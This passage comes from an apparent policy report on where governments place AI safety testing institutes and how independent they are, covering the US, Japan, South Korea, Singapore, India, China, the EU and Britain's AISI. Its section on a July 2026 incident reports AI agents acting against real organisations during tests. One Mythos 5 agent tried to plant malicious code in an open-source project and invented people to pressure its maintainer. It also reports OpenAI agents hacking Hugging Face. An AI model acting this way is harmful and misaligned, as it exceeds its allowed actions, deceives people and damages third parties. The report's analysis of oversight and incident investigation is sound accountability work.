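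The bill would also authorise $20 million a year, about a third more than the centre has now. Obernolte called this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The draft would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts on special pay, and the law would expire after five years.

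The American Institute of Physics's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records no action after the committee's vote on 25 June. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. A Senate bill, S. 3952, has not become law either. It would likewise create a centre for AI standards at NIST, along with a consortium and a programme of test facilities, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

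Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more ambitious plan in June, the draft Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. It would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer. The centre would license the private auditors that large AI developers would have to hire. Licensing auditors is close to regulation, and NIST's good relations with industry depend on its not being a regulator, which probably explains the move.

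The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, which most Democrats thought went too far. Its sponsors have since tried to pass it in pieces. One piece, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, proposed it on 23 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*), and it too is still a bill. Going further has some support in both parties. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

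Some lawmakers would rather put testing in another department. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Transformer reported that members of the House had discussed moving the centre to Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's mission is economic growth. H.R. 9363 would only allow the commerce secretary to study moving the centre within the Commerce Department.

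The Department of Energy is the most plausible of these hosts. Its supercomputers could solve the centre's shortage of computing power. It also has national security expertise and laboratories accustomed to classified work, so a centre there could work more closely with classified programmes and help build secret tests of the kind that the NSA now controls. The department has more experience than NIST of running large technical projects. However, the White House could still remove the centre's director after four days in the post.

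## Placing the institute in a research body, a network or a regulator

A government can also put its institute outside the ministry, in an agency, a research institute or a university. The host employs the staff and runs the laboratory. The ministry usually still pays for the work and chooses the host, so it can keep considerable control without giving daily orders. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have each done a version of this, while India and China have spread the work across existing laboratories. The European Commission instead put its testers in the office that enforces its AI law.

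### Japan: one agency and twelve ministries

Japan founded its institute, J-AISI, in February 2024 and placed it in IPA, a public agency known in English as the Information-technology Promotion Agency until mid-2026 and now as the Innovation Platform Agency. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency oversee the institute's secretariat there. But twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part in the institute, according to J-AISI (2026), so IPA is only one of many bodies with a say in its work.

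The ministries act through two committees. Senior officials sit on a council, led by the Cabinet Office, that passes government policy to the institute and receives reports on its plans and results. Less senior officials join the partner laboratories on a steering committee, chaired by J-AISI's director, that deals with how the institute runs. Responsibility is therefore even more dispersed than in France.

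J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls the institute "a virtual organization" whose many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Its partners also have different rules for handling information. This is a weakness for a body that hopes to test unreleased models, because developers will want to know exactly who can see their confidential information.

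J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance company. An insurer mostly buys AI, so the conflict of interest is milder than it would be with a developer of frontier models. Still, the Japanese government describes J-AISI as a neutral third party, and Sompo is a large company affected by the guidelines the institute writes.

The harshest assessment of J-AISI came from Japan's Cabinet Office, which leads the institute's council. The office's April 2026 draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), put the staff at 31, some of whom also had jobs at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. The Cabinet Office found that J-AISI had not been able to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, and had not checked models for hidden backdoors. The national laboratories had the expertise, but J-AISI could not lead them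 and could only use what they had already produced. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name.

J-AISI had also paid NEC and other companies to build a tool that automatically checks for harmful output. This is probably the tool J-AISI released as open source in September 2025 and listed among its own achievements. Contracting out is a sensible way for an institute of thirty people to get a tool built, but much of the knowledge stays with the contractor.

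Japan has dropped the plan for J-AISI to do no research, which Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024. In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told two ministers to build the institute up towards 200 people, the size of Britain's. The government set aside ¥8.8 billion for it in a supplementary budget, more than twenty times the ¥380 million of the year before. The Cabinet Office now wants J-AISI to test frontier models itself, including whether they can help people make chemical and biological weapons. It plans for the institute to have 60 staff in the 2026 financial year and 100 by 2028, fewer than the 200 Takaichi set as a goal. J-AISI has also merged its six teams into three, one of which does evaluation and research.

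The Cabinet Office transfers the institute's new money to METI, which passes it to IPA as a grant, and IPA pays contractors. METI wrote in a January 2026 funding plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, that part of this work is meant to get companies to invest more in AI. The institute has adopted a similar aim, which Murakami (2026) described in *JAI-Trust*, a presentation on the institute's benchmarks, as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

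METI also has a Japanese model to promote. In December 2025, Takaichi instructed METI's minister both to strengthen J-AISI and to press ahead with a domestic foundation model. The government has since committed up to ¥1 trillion to a model from a SoftBank-led consortium, as Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*. That is more than a hundred times the institute's supplementary budget. If J-AISI found a serious fault in the SoftBank model, it would have to report the fault to a council that includes METI.

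Ministries can also influence the institute through its staff. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking them to lend it thirteen officials for a year or two. Three would help run the institute, including its planning, accounts and personnel. An official on loan expects to return to a ministry that will decide on their next promotion, and so has a reason not to embarrass it. The loans could also help, because these officials will take what they learn about testing back to their ministries. This is partly why the governing Liberal Democratic Party had asked for the loans.

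The party also wanted the Cabinet Office and METI to supervise J-AISI jointly and give it a stable grant. Joint supervision would reduce METI's control, and a stable grant would make it easier to offer people permanent jobs, which is difficult with one-off funding. But joint supervision needs a change in the law, and it would add to the layers that J-AISI complains about. The institute's organisation chart of July 2026 still put its secretariat under METI and the Digital Agency.

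Later that month the cabinet approved a new national AI strategy, which MLex summarised in *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). The strategy makes Japan's Cabinet Office the lead ministry for strengthening J-AISI and promises a system for turning the institute's test results into changes to rules, guidelines and ministries' own practice. If that system works, having so many ministries involved could become an advantage, since they would make the changes.

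### South Korea: a research institute with a place in the law

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory, and planned for about 30 staff. The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees it. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which gave the institute a legal basis that the British and American institutes still lack.

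Under the Act, the science minister is to "establish, designate, or operate" a safety institute, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. This wording would probably let the minister move the institute to another laboratory without asking the Assembly. The ministry also drafted the more detailed rules in a decree of November 2025, which covered how the government designates the institute and how the institute operates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*.

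According to Jie (2026), South Korea became the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier models when the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) lists a version promulgated on 20 January, in which Article 12 covers the safety institute. The next chapter covers developing AI technology and fostering the AI industry.

The laboratory employs the testers, but the science ministry is their main funder and probably the first to read their results. The ministry also enforces the Act, and the International Trade Administration, an American government agency that advises exporters, describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation". For at least a year from January 2026, the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. An alarming test result in 2026 would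 therefore go to a regulator that is delaying most enforcement.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, wants the institute to do more. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes amending Article 12 so that the institute can test systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF wants this to replace rules based on how much computing power went into a model, which it considers a poor guide to risk. A clear mandate to publish would also help the institute's independence, because it would make it harder for the ministry to withhold results.

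### Singapore: a university centre chosen by government

Singapore's institute looks more independent than the others because it belongs to a university. It is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). In June 2022 the communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had appointed NTU to set up the centre. IMDA is a government agency that both regulates and promotes the country's digital industries. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board, the centre's original purpose was to study "trust technologies", such as ways of protecting privacy, and help local businesses grow. IMDA made it the national AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, as NTU announced in *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

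IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre through a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, according to the Digital Trust Centre. The grant covers all of the centre's research and began well over a year before the centre took on AI safety, so it is a poor guide to how much Singapore spends on testing models.

IMDA thus chose the host, helps to fund it and gave it its title. It is also a working partner: Singapore AISI's *About Us* says the centre leads the country's AI safety work "in partnership with" IMDA. A partner normally sees results before the public does. IMDA could also get a subject dropped by leaving it out of the next grant, without having to give an order.

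The university still offers some protection, because academics expect to publish under their own names and NTU would have more reason than a ministry's directorate to resist an order to change a finding. But this protects individual results better than the programme, because professors can't do research that nobody will fund.

Researchers and officials are also not clearly separated in Singapore, because the institute's tasks include developing policy. The arrangement has otherwise suited a small country, since it required no new organisation or law and the institute soon took a prominent part in international work. The institute has published reports on the international network's joint tests, and in January 2026 J-AISI brought Japanese security companies to Singapore's red-teaming challenge, where participants attack AI systems to find their weaknesses.

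Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore with South Korea and Canada as countries that rely on the research community to put AI safety into practice. It contrasts them with Britain and the United States, which built up testing ability inside government. Japan hopes to combine the two approaches by having companies and laboratories help write the benchmarks while the government learns to run them.

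### India and China: networks of existing laboratories

In a network, as in France, a small hub relies on the staff of existing laboratories. A government that disliked one laboratory's findings would find it hard to silence all the laboratories. But each laboratory is another place from which a developer's secrets could leak. The hub also needs enough money or authority to persuade the laboratories to change their plans, and J-AISI has had too little of either.

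India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a hub with universities and research institutes as its spokes. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The mission invites researchers to propose projects on subjects such as bias and deepfakes, and chooses which to fund. The ministry can't order a professor at one of the spokes to test a particular model, but it can refuse to fund a test if it doesn't want to see the result. Researchers see their results first, and the mission sees them because it funds the work.

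The IndiaAI Mission also pays for computing power and Indian foundation models, so India's hub has much the same conflict as an institute in an industry department. When the cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, it planned to spend about ₹104 billion over five years, including around ₹0.2 billion (0.2 percent) on safe and trusted AI. That allocation predates the institute's announcement, so it is a poor guide to the institute's current funding, but it gives an idea of the mission's priorities.

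The international network of institutes met in India in February 2026, alongside the country's AI summit, but India is not one of the network's ten members. China isn't a member either.

China's representative is harder to identify. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it as China's counterpart to the institutes abroad. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is among its prominent supporters.

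Some of the association's members are therefore official bodies, and it could hardly represent China abroad if the government objected. But the association is a network of institutions, not a government agency. It has no publicly known statute or budget, and no minister visibly answers for it. Its members take instructions and money from their own parent organisations. It has also been more visible in international discussions than in testing models. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which calls itself Beijing-AISI in English, is a separate body despite its name.

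The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, holds most of the official power over Chinese models. Companies must submit a security assessment to it before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These checks deal heavily with political content, so passing them is weak evidence that a model could not help someone make a weapon. Japan's Cabinet Office reviewed other countries' institutes in April 2026, and its entry for China described Beijing's proposal for an international AI organisation but did not name a Chinese institute. A foreign government can share a warning about a dangerous model with Chinese experts through the association, but should not assume that doing so informs the Chinese state.

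### The European Commission: testers inside the regulator

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 inside DG CONNECT, its digital policy department, rather than as a separate agency. The Office's staff work for the Commission, and the EU budget funds it. Its first director, Lucilla Sioli, was already a senior official in DG CONNECT. The director reports to the head of that department, who answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology.

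No national minister is in this reporting line. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, so a French or German minister who wanted to protect a national AI company would have to lobby the Commission, which can work. Both countries pressed for lighter rules on foundation models during the AI Act negotiations, when France had Mistral to consider and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

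One unit inside the Office works on the safety of models and another on regulation and compliance, both under the same director. Other units promote AI research and innovation. J-AISI describes the arrangement as "a unified team" that is in charge of the law and also promotes the use of AI. The Office's dual mandate is more complete than DSIT's was, because DSIT's testers did not enforce anything. The closest parallel is the US Atomic Energy Commission before 1974.

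J-AISI put the Office's size at about 60 people in March 2026, while the Commission has given a figure of more than 125. J-AISI may have left out the units that promote AI. Either way, far fewer people can test a frontier model, and those specialists also have to help with enforcement cases.

Enforcement became a larger part of the job on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models and the legal right to demand access to those models. Colleagues who can open a case are now likely to be the first to read a worrying test result, which is an advantage over the British arrangement. The enforcers can also ask the testers what a result means before accusing a company.

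The disadvantage of putting testers in a regulator is that their results can become evidence. A developer's lawyers will examine how the testers chose their questions and whether they followed procedure, so the testers have to be more careful and will probably be slower. They may have to wait for a case to end before they publish. Developers also have less reason to mention a weakness informally to a regulator's staff than to NIST's. And since the Commission as a whole is responsible for a fine, commissioners worried about trade with the United States may take an interest in a case that began with a laboratory result.

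The Commission can partly separate testing from enforcement by using outsiders. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in evaluating models for risks that included biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. The Commission writes and pays for the contracts, so it has the same kind of influence over the contractors that IMDA has over the centre at NTU. Although the Commission also chooses the members of a scientific panel of independent experts, that panel has more freedom because the AI Act lets it alert the Office to a dangerous model without being asked.

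## Choosing a legal form and deciding who answers for the institute

After choosing a host department, a government still has to decide how legally independent of ministers the institute should be. AISI could stay in the Cabinet Office, where it moved in July 2026, either as an ordinary unit or as an agency with its own chief executive and accounts. Parliament could also pass an act giving it duties that no minister acting alone could remove. In 2024, Labour ministers promised AISI more independence, but it is still a unit in a department.

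### The four British forms

Britain has four main forms of public body that could house a testing institute. The further a body is from ministerial control, the longer it usually takes to set up and the harder it is to close.

| Form | Who appoints and removes the head | Who signs the accounts | Who answers in Parliament | Time to create | How it can be closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a department | Senior officials, under civil service rules | The permanent secretary, within the department's accounts | The minister | Days or weeks | By a minister's decision |
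| Executive agency | The department, usually with the minister's approval | The agency's chief executive | The minister, with the chief executive answering on detail | Several months to a year or more | By a minister's decision |
| Non-departmental public body | The minister appoints the chair and board, and the board usually appoints the chief executive | The chief executive | The minister for policy and overall performance, the chair and chief executive for daily work | About one to two years if it needs an act | Usually by another act, if an act created it |
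| Non-ministerial department | Ministers usually appoint the chair, and the founding act often limits the grounds for removal | The chief executive | Its own head before committees, while a minister elsewhere handles questions and bills | About two years | Usually by another act |

AISI is currently a unit within a department, which is the quickest form to create. But its spending appears only in the department's accounts, so an outsider may not notice if officials move money out of testing.

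An executive agency is legally part of its department and its staff are civil servants, but it publishes its own audited accounts, and a published framework document sets out which decisions belong to the minister and which to the chief executive. Ministers can close an executive agency without asking Parliament. In August 2020, during the pandemic, the health secretary announced that one such agency, Public Health England, would close. Its successor, the UK Health Security Agency, had fully taken over fourteen months later.

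Agencies can also make it unclear who is to blame for a failure. After prisoners escaped from Parkhurst prison in 1995, the home secretary, Michael Howard, argued that ministers were responsible for policy and the Prison Service, an executive agency, for operations. He then dismissed the agency's head, Derek Lewis. An AI minister could make the same distinction after a failed test and dismiss the institute's chief executive.

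A non-departmental public body usually has its own legal identity, its own staff and a board between it and the minister. ARIA, the research funding agency, is separated from ministers in this way. The government announced it in February 2021, Parliament passed its act a year later, and it formally came into being in January 2023. The act prevents ministers from dissolving ARIA for ten years. It also exempts ARIA from freedom of information law, so a statute does not necessarily make a body more open.

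The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, may be a better model for AISI, because its job is to tell ministers things they may not want to hear. The chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. The OBR started as an interim body in May 2010 and got its own act ten months later. AISI could follow the same route, since it could continue testing while Parliament debated a bill.

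Some non-departmental public bodies only give advice and can be set up without an act of Parliament. One example on the Institute for Government's list of new public bodies is the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, which the business department sponsors. A council like this could not run a laboratory, but the form would suit a scientific board that oversaw one. The list also includes Great British Railways, which rail and transport officials convened while its bill was still going through Parliament.

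A non-ministerial department has no minister at its head. The Food Standards Agency was set up in this form after the BSE crisis, when critics said the agriculture ministry could not both promote farming and protect consumers. The government published its plans in January 1998, and the agency opened in April 2000. Its founding act lets it publish its advice to ministers, a right AISI lacks. But the form mostly suits bodies that regulate or enforce, and an institute of a few hundred people with no such powers would struggle to justify the overheads of a whole department.

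Cabinet Office guidance makes any of the three more distant forms hard to get. It treats a new arm's-length body as a last resort, and the tests are whether the function is technical, needs political impartiality, or has to establish facts independently of ministers. A testing institute has a good claim on all three grounds. But in spring 2025 the Cabinet Office told departments to justify each of their arm's-length bodies or else close it, merge it or take over its work. Any minister who wanted to turn AISI into one would therefore have been arguing against government policy.

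### How the promise of independence faded

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July said only that the government would seek to establish suitable legislation, and listed no AI bill. According to eWEEK, a technology news site, Peter Kyle told technology executives soon after taking office that the coming bill would focus on large language models and turn the institute into an "arm's length government body".

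This promise was vaguer than it sounded, because an executive agency is also an arm's-length body. Kyle could have kept it by making AISI an executive agency, without waiting for the bill. AISI would then have gained separate accounts and a framework document but little protection from him, which was probably less than supporters of a statutory institute had hoped for.

The bill did not arrive, and eWEEK linked the delay to Keir Starmer's move towards a more business-friendly policy and to the worry that strict rules would drive away investors. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, pointed to existing regulators instead. The government did the same when a peer asked in October. A parliamentarian who asked when the government would consult on frontier AI was given no date. Writing in PoliticsHome's *Labour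 must deliver its promised AI bill*, the parliamentarian complained that everyone involved already knew what to do, which was to put AISI on a statutory footing and give it regulatory powers.

The government's answers changed little until the summer of 2026. In May an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, given warnings that AI might threaten human existence. Narayan replied by pointing to existing regulation and new powers over chatbots, neither of which deals with an unreleased frontier model. In August, after AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, he defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

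### Where the argument stands in late 2026

Ministers now say different things about legislation. In September the government refused to back the MP Alex Sobel's private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but left room for narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On 12 October Narayan told an audience at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

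The plans announced that day were modest. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but no British law lets the minister enforce this. The plans did not include a new legal status for AISI.

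Narayan opened the Imperial speech with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors. Narayan argued that earlier laws to protect child workers had failed because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate is an odd precedent for a voluntary system, because the act of Parliament that created it gave inspectors the right to enter mills, and AISI has no equivalent right to examine a model.

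In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models because a British law could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, noted that the interview followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister. Six days earlier, Burnham had listed independent checks on developers among his four principles, though he was proposing them to the world rather than for a British bill.

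In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). The body would be separate from AISI, which could then remain a laboratory.

In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Among other things, they said that Britain has no statutory powers to get access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The committee called AISI's work invaluable but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. All ten gaps concern the rules for AI and the companies that make it, not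 AISI's independence from ministers. The committee thought decisions on acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

Outside Parliament, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) called AISI highly effective in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but warned that its way of working was under threat because it depends on developers' goodwill for early access. They thought the institute had a chance to prove its value beyond those relationships.

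### What a statute would protect

People who call for a statutory AISI may want either of two laws, which Parliament could pass separately. One would protect the institute from ministers by setting out its purpose, its director's term and its right to publish. The other would give it power over companies, such as a legal right to test their models.

Reynolds's objection applies only to a law that gives power over companies. An act that stopped a minister from rewriting AISI's reports would impose no duties on OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither would have a reason to keep its products out of Britain. The objection has some force against compulsory testing, because most leading developers are American or Chinese, as the committee acknowledged, and Britain is a smaller market than the European Union, which now has a legal right of access. But Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from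 AISI while testing was voluntary, so avoiding a law has not secured access.

The best argument for a protective law is that AISI's current freedoms depend on whoever is in office. An act could give the director sole approval over the wording of findings and require ministers to publish any instruction about what to test. It would also make the institute harder to close, which the government can now do without Parliament's permission. Starmer announced the abolition of NHS England, a statutory body, in March 2025, but the government needed an act to carry it out, which gave Parliament a chance to object.

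The more precisely Parliament defined the remit in an act, the better the act would protect it. If a 2023 act had listed bias among AISI's subjects, Kyle would have needed Parliament to amend it before he dropped the subject in 2025, but if the act had referred only to "risks from advanced AI", he could have dropped bias without an amendment. Ministers can also shrink a statutory body without abolishing it. In 2010 the government moved nutrition policy in England from the Food Standards Agency to the health department, and the agency's act did not prevent the move.

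A precise list would also go out of date. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes the subject as an emerging concept and notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Parliament could easily set a definition that testers regretted two years later, and then have no time to amend it. It would be better to put a broad purpose in the act and list the subjects in a published letter, which the minister could change after giving Parliament reasons. South Korea's law similarly leaves much of the detail to a decree.

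Delay is a more serious objection to giving AISI new powers than to protecting it in law. AISI could carry on as a unit while a protective bill went through, as the OBR did. But a bill that also compelled companies to open their models would attract lobbying and hundreds of amendments, which could delay the protective clauses. A government that wanted both the powers and the protection would do well to introduce them in separate bills.

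The most serious objection to a statutory AISI is that it could blur accountability. When school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, Ofqual, the exams regulator for England and a non-ministerial department, used an algorithm to set grades. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told it to keep results broadly in line with earlier years. After the grades caused a public outcry, Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and Williamson stayed in office. Parents could reasonably have wondered which of them had been in charge. If a statutory AISI missed a dangerous flaw in a model, its minister could also say that someone else was responsible for the tests.

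Keeping the institute inside a department avoids this only if the minister gives Parliament a full account when something goes wrong, as it did at AISI in the summer of 2026.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of models' cyber abilities. AI agents in the test had acted against real people and organisations without being told to. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

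AISI's own staff investigated the incident. They declared a security incident, stopped the tests within about an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, finding 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted others who were affected. It also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had taken the actions.

AISI published a summary, the *Incident Report*, and a longer technical report. According to the summary, AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, which it described as common practice in such tests. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that nobody had monitored the agents' actions in real time. Some of the tasks also contained mistakes that made them look impossible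 to solve by the intended route.

The summary also shows why self-investigation is awkward. AISI wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which is true, but it found the behaviour by accident, through general security monitoring, after an agent had spent days on the attempt. An outside investigator might have written more about who approved the test and less about what it revealed about the models.

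On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and Anthropic analysed the model separately. The decisions of AISI's managers got much less attention after the first report.

### What ministers told Parliament

Narayan told the Commons about the incident in a written statement (HCWS314) on 7 September, 41 days after AISI discovered it. Parliament was in recess for most of August, so part of the delay is understandable. The statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), also covered incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

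Narayan told MPs that AISI had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and that it was now tightening its controls with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. He disclosed that internet access had been "enabled by design". His statement left out the number of unsanctioned actions, the fake identities and AISI's admission that it had been slow to reconsider the risk, all of which were in AISI's own report.

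Narayan's statement to Parliament said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". This applied to AISI as well as to the companies, so the minister was implying that his own institute could have prevented its incident by following known advice. He didn't say who had been responsible for the decision.

Parliament did not press the point very hard either. Three days before the statement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, sent Narayan a House of Commons letter asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She asked in detail about the incident at OpenAI but not about the one at AISI. On the day of the statement, Byrne was still trying to arrange his committee's first meeting with the institute. AISI gave evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation,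 Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

This somewhat weakens the case for keeping AISI within a department. A minister did answer, and named the institute, but gave little detail and answered in a form that did not allow MPs to ask questions on the spot. A chief executive with a published duty to report serious incidents to a committee would probably have told Parliament more, and sooner.

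### Whether an outside body should have led the inquiry

AISI had to run the first stage itself because its staff needed to stop the agents at once. They knew the systems and had permission to handle unreleased models, and no outsider could have done this within an hour.

But the later stage involved judging decisions that AISI's own managers had made. AISI recognised the problem and said it intended to have METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, conduct an independent review. AISI was still working out the review's scope when it published its report. Narayan did not mention the review to Parliament, and METR does not appear to have published one by early December.

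OpenAI, a private company, gave outside investigators access faster. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A public institute set up to check on companies should be able to give outsiders access just as quickly.

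The OpenAI inquiry had its own limits. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, required by law if necessary. METR similarly wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

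METR would not have been ideal to lead the British inquiry, because it relies on the same developers as AISI for access and its staff belong to the same small professional community. The National Cyber Security Centre has security-cleared experts and a strong reputation, but it was advising AISI on the repairs and is part of the same government. A reasonable compromise would have been to appoint a senior person from outside METR and the Centre who had a background in accident investigation, with technical help from both.

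Britain already has a model for this in the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. It is part of the Department for Transport, but the law protects the independence of its investigations and requires it to publish its reports. It looks for causes rather than someone to punish, which encourages people to talk. Parliament could give an AI incident investigator the same protection without creating a new organisation. Until it does, a minister can commission an outside review and promise in advance to send it to the relevant committee unedited, as Narayan could have done in August.

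### Safeguards that need no new body

A minister can adopt most of the useful protections by signing and publishing a document. A later minister could revoke it, but would have to do so publicly.

The document should begin with the institute's remit, which would list the subjects the institute must test and commit the minister to giving the relevant committee written reasons before removing one. Kyle's written statement of February 2025 explained the change to MPs only after he had announced it in Munich. The remit should also say when the public will learn which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing. Secrecy makes sense before a model's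 release but much less afterwards, and a yearly list of tested models would reveal few secrets.

The director should have a fixed term of around five years, so that the appointment does not end with each election or reshuffle. The department could let the committee question its preferred candidate before confirming the appointment, as already happens with many public posts, and promise to publish its reasons if it removed the director early. These measures would be weaker than the OBR's law, which lets a committee block a dismissal. But they would make it much more embarrassing to remove a director the way Collin Burns was removed from the American centre, after four days.

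A duty to publish needs a deadline, because without one an institute can delay an awkward report indefinitely without formally suppressing it. Air accident investigators aim to publish within twelve months and must issue an interim statement if they can't. Frontier models change too fast for that, so three months after a model's release would be a better target. The director could withhold details that would help an attacker, but would have to say that something was missing and roughly why. Incidents at the institute itself need a shorter deadline, and the report should go to Parliament and the minister at the same time.

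Developers will want to see a report before it is published. They should be able to correct factual errors and ask the institute to leave out trade secrets or security details, but not change a conclusion or delay publication past the deadline. METR publishes a statement of the developer's rights over a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It adds that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments led only to minor changes in wording, clarity and method.

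However, readers see such a statement only if the developer allows the review to be published. If Anthropic had vetoed a review, readers would have seen neither the review nor the statement. A state institute should therefore refuse any agreement that gives the developer a veto, though it may lose access to some models. It should also record each test in a register when the test begins and open the register to the public once the model is released, so that anyone can see if a report is missing.

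Somebody independent has to check that the institute keeps to these rules. AISI already has an advisory board, but advisers who see only finished reports can't tell what was cut from the drafts. A scientific board would be more useful if it could see test plans, the register and the reasons for dropping a test, and could publicly disagree with the director or the minister. Its members would need security clearance and could have no financial interest in the companies whose models the institute tests. That will rule out some of the best-qualified people, so the board may have to draw more on universities and on fields such as aviation and medicine, where scientists have long experience of reporting results that are unwelcome to manufacturers.

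## Securing models, staff, computing and money

An AI safety institute with no models to test is of little use, however good its founding document. It also needs people who can design the tests, computers to run them on, some secret information and a reliable budget. The host department controls only some of these. In September 2026 AISI was in the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister than DSIT had ever been, but it still lost early access to some American models, apparently because the White House wanted to see them first.

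### What a voluntary agreement gives the testers

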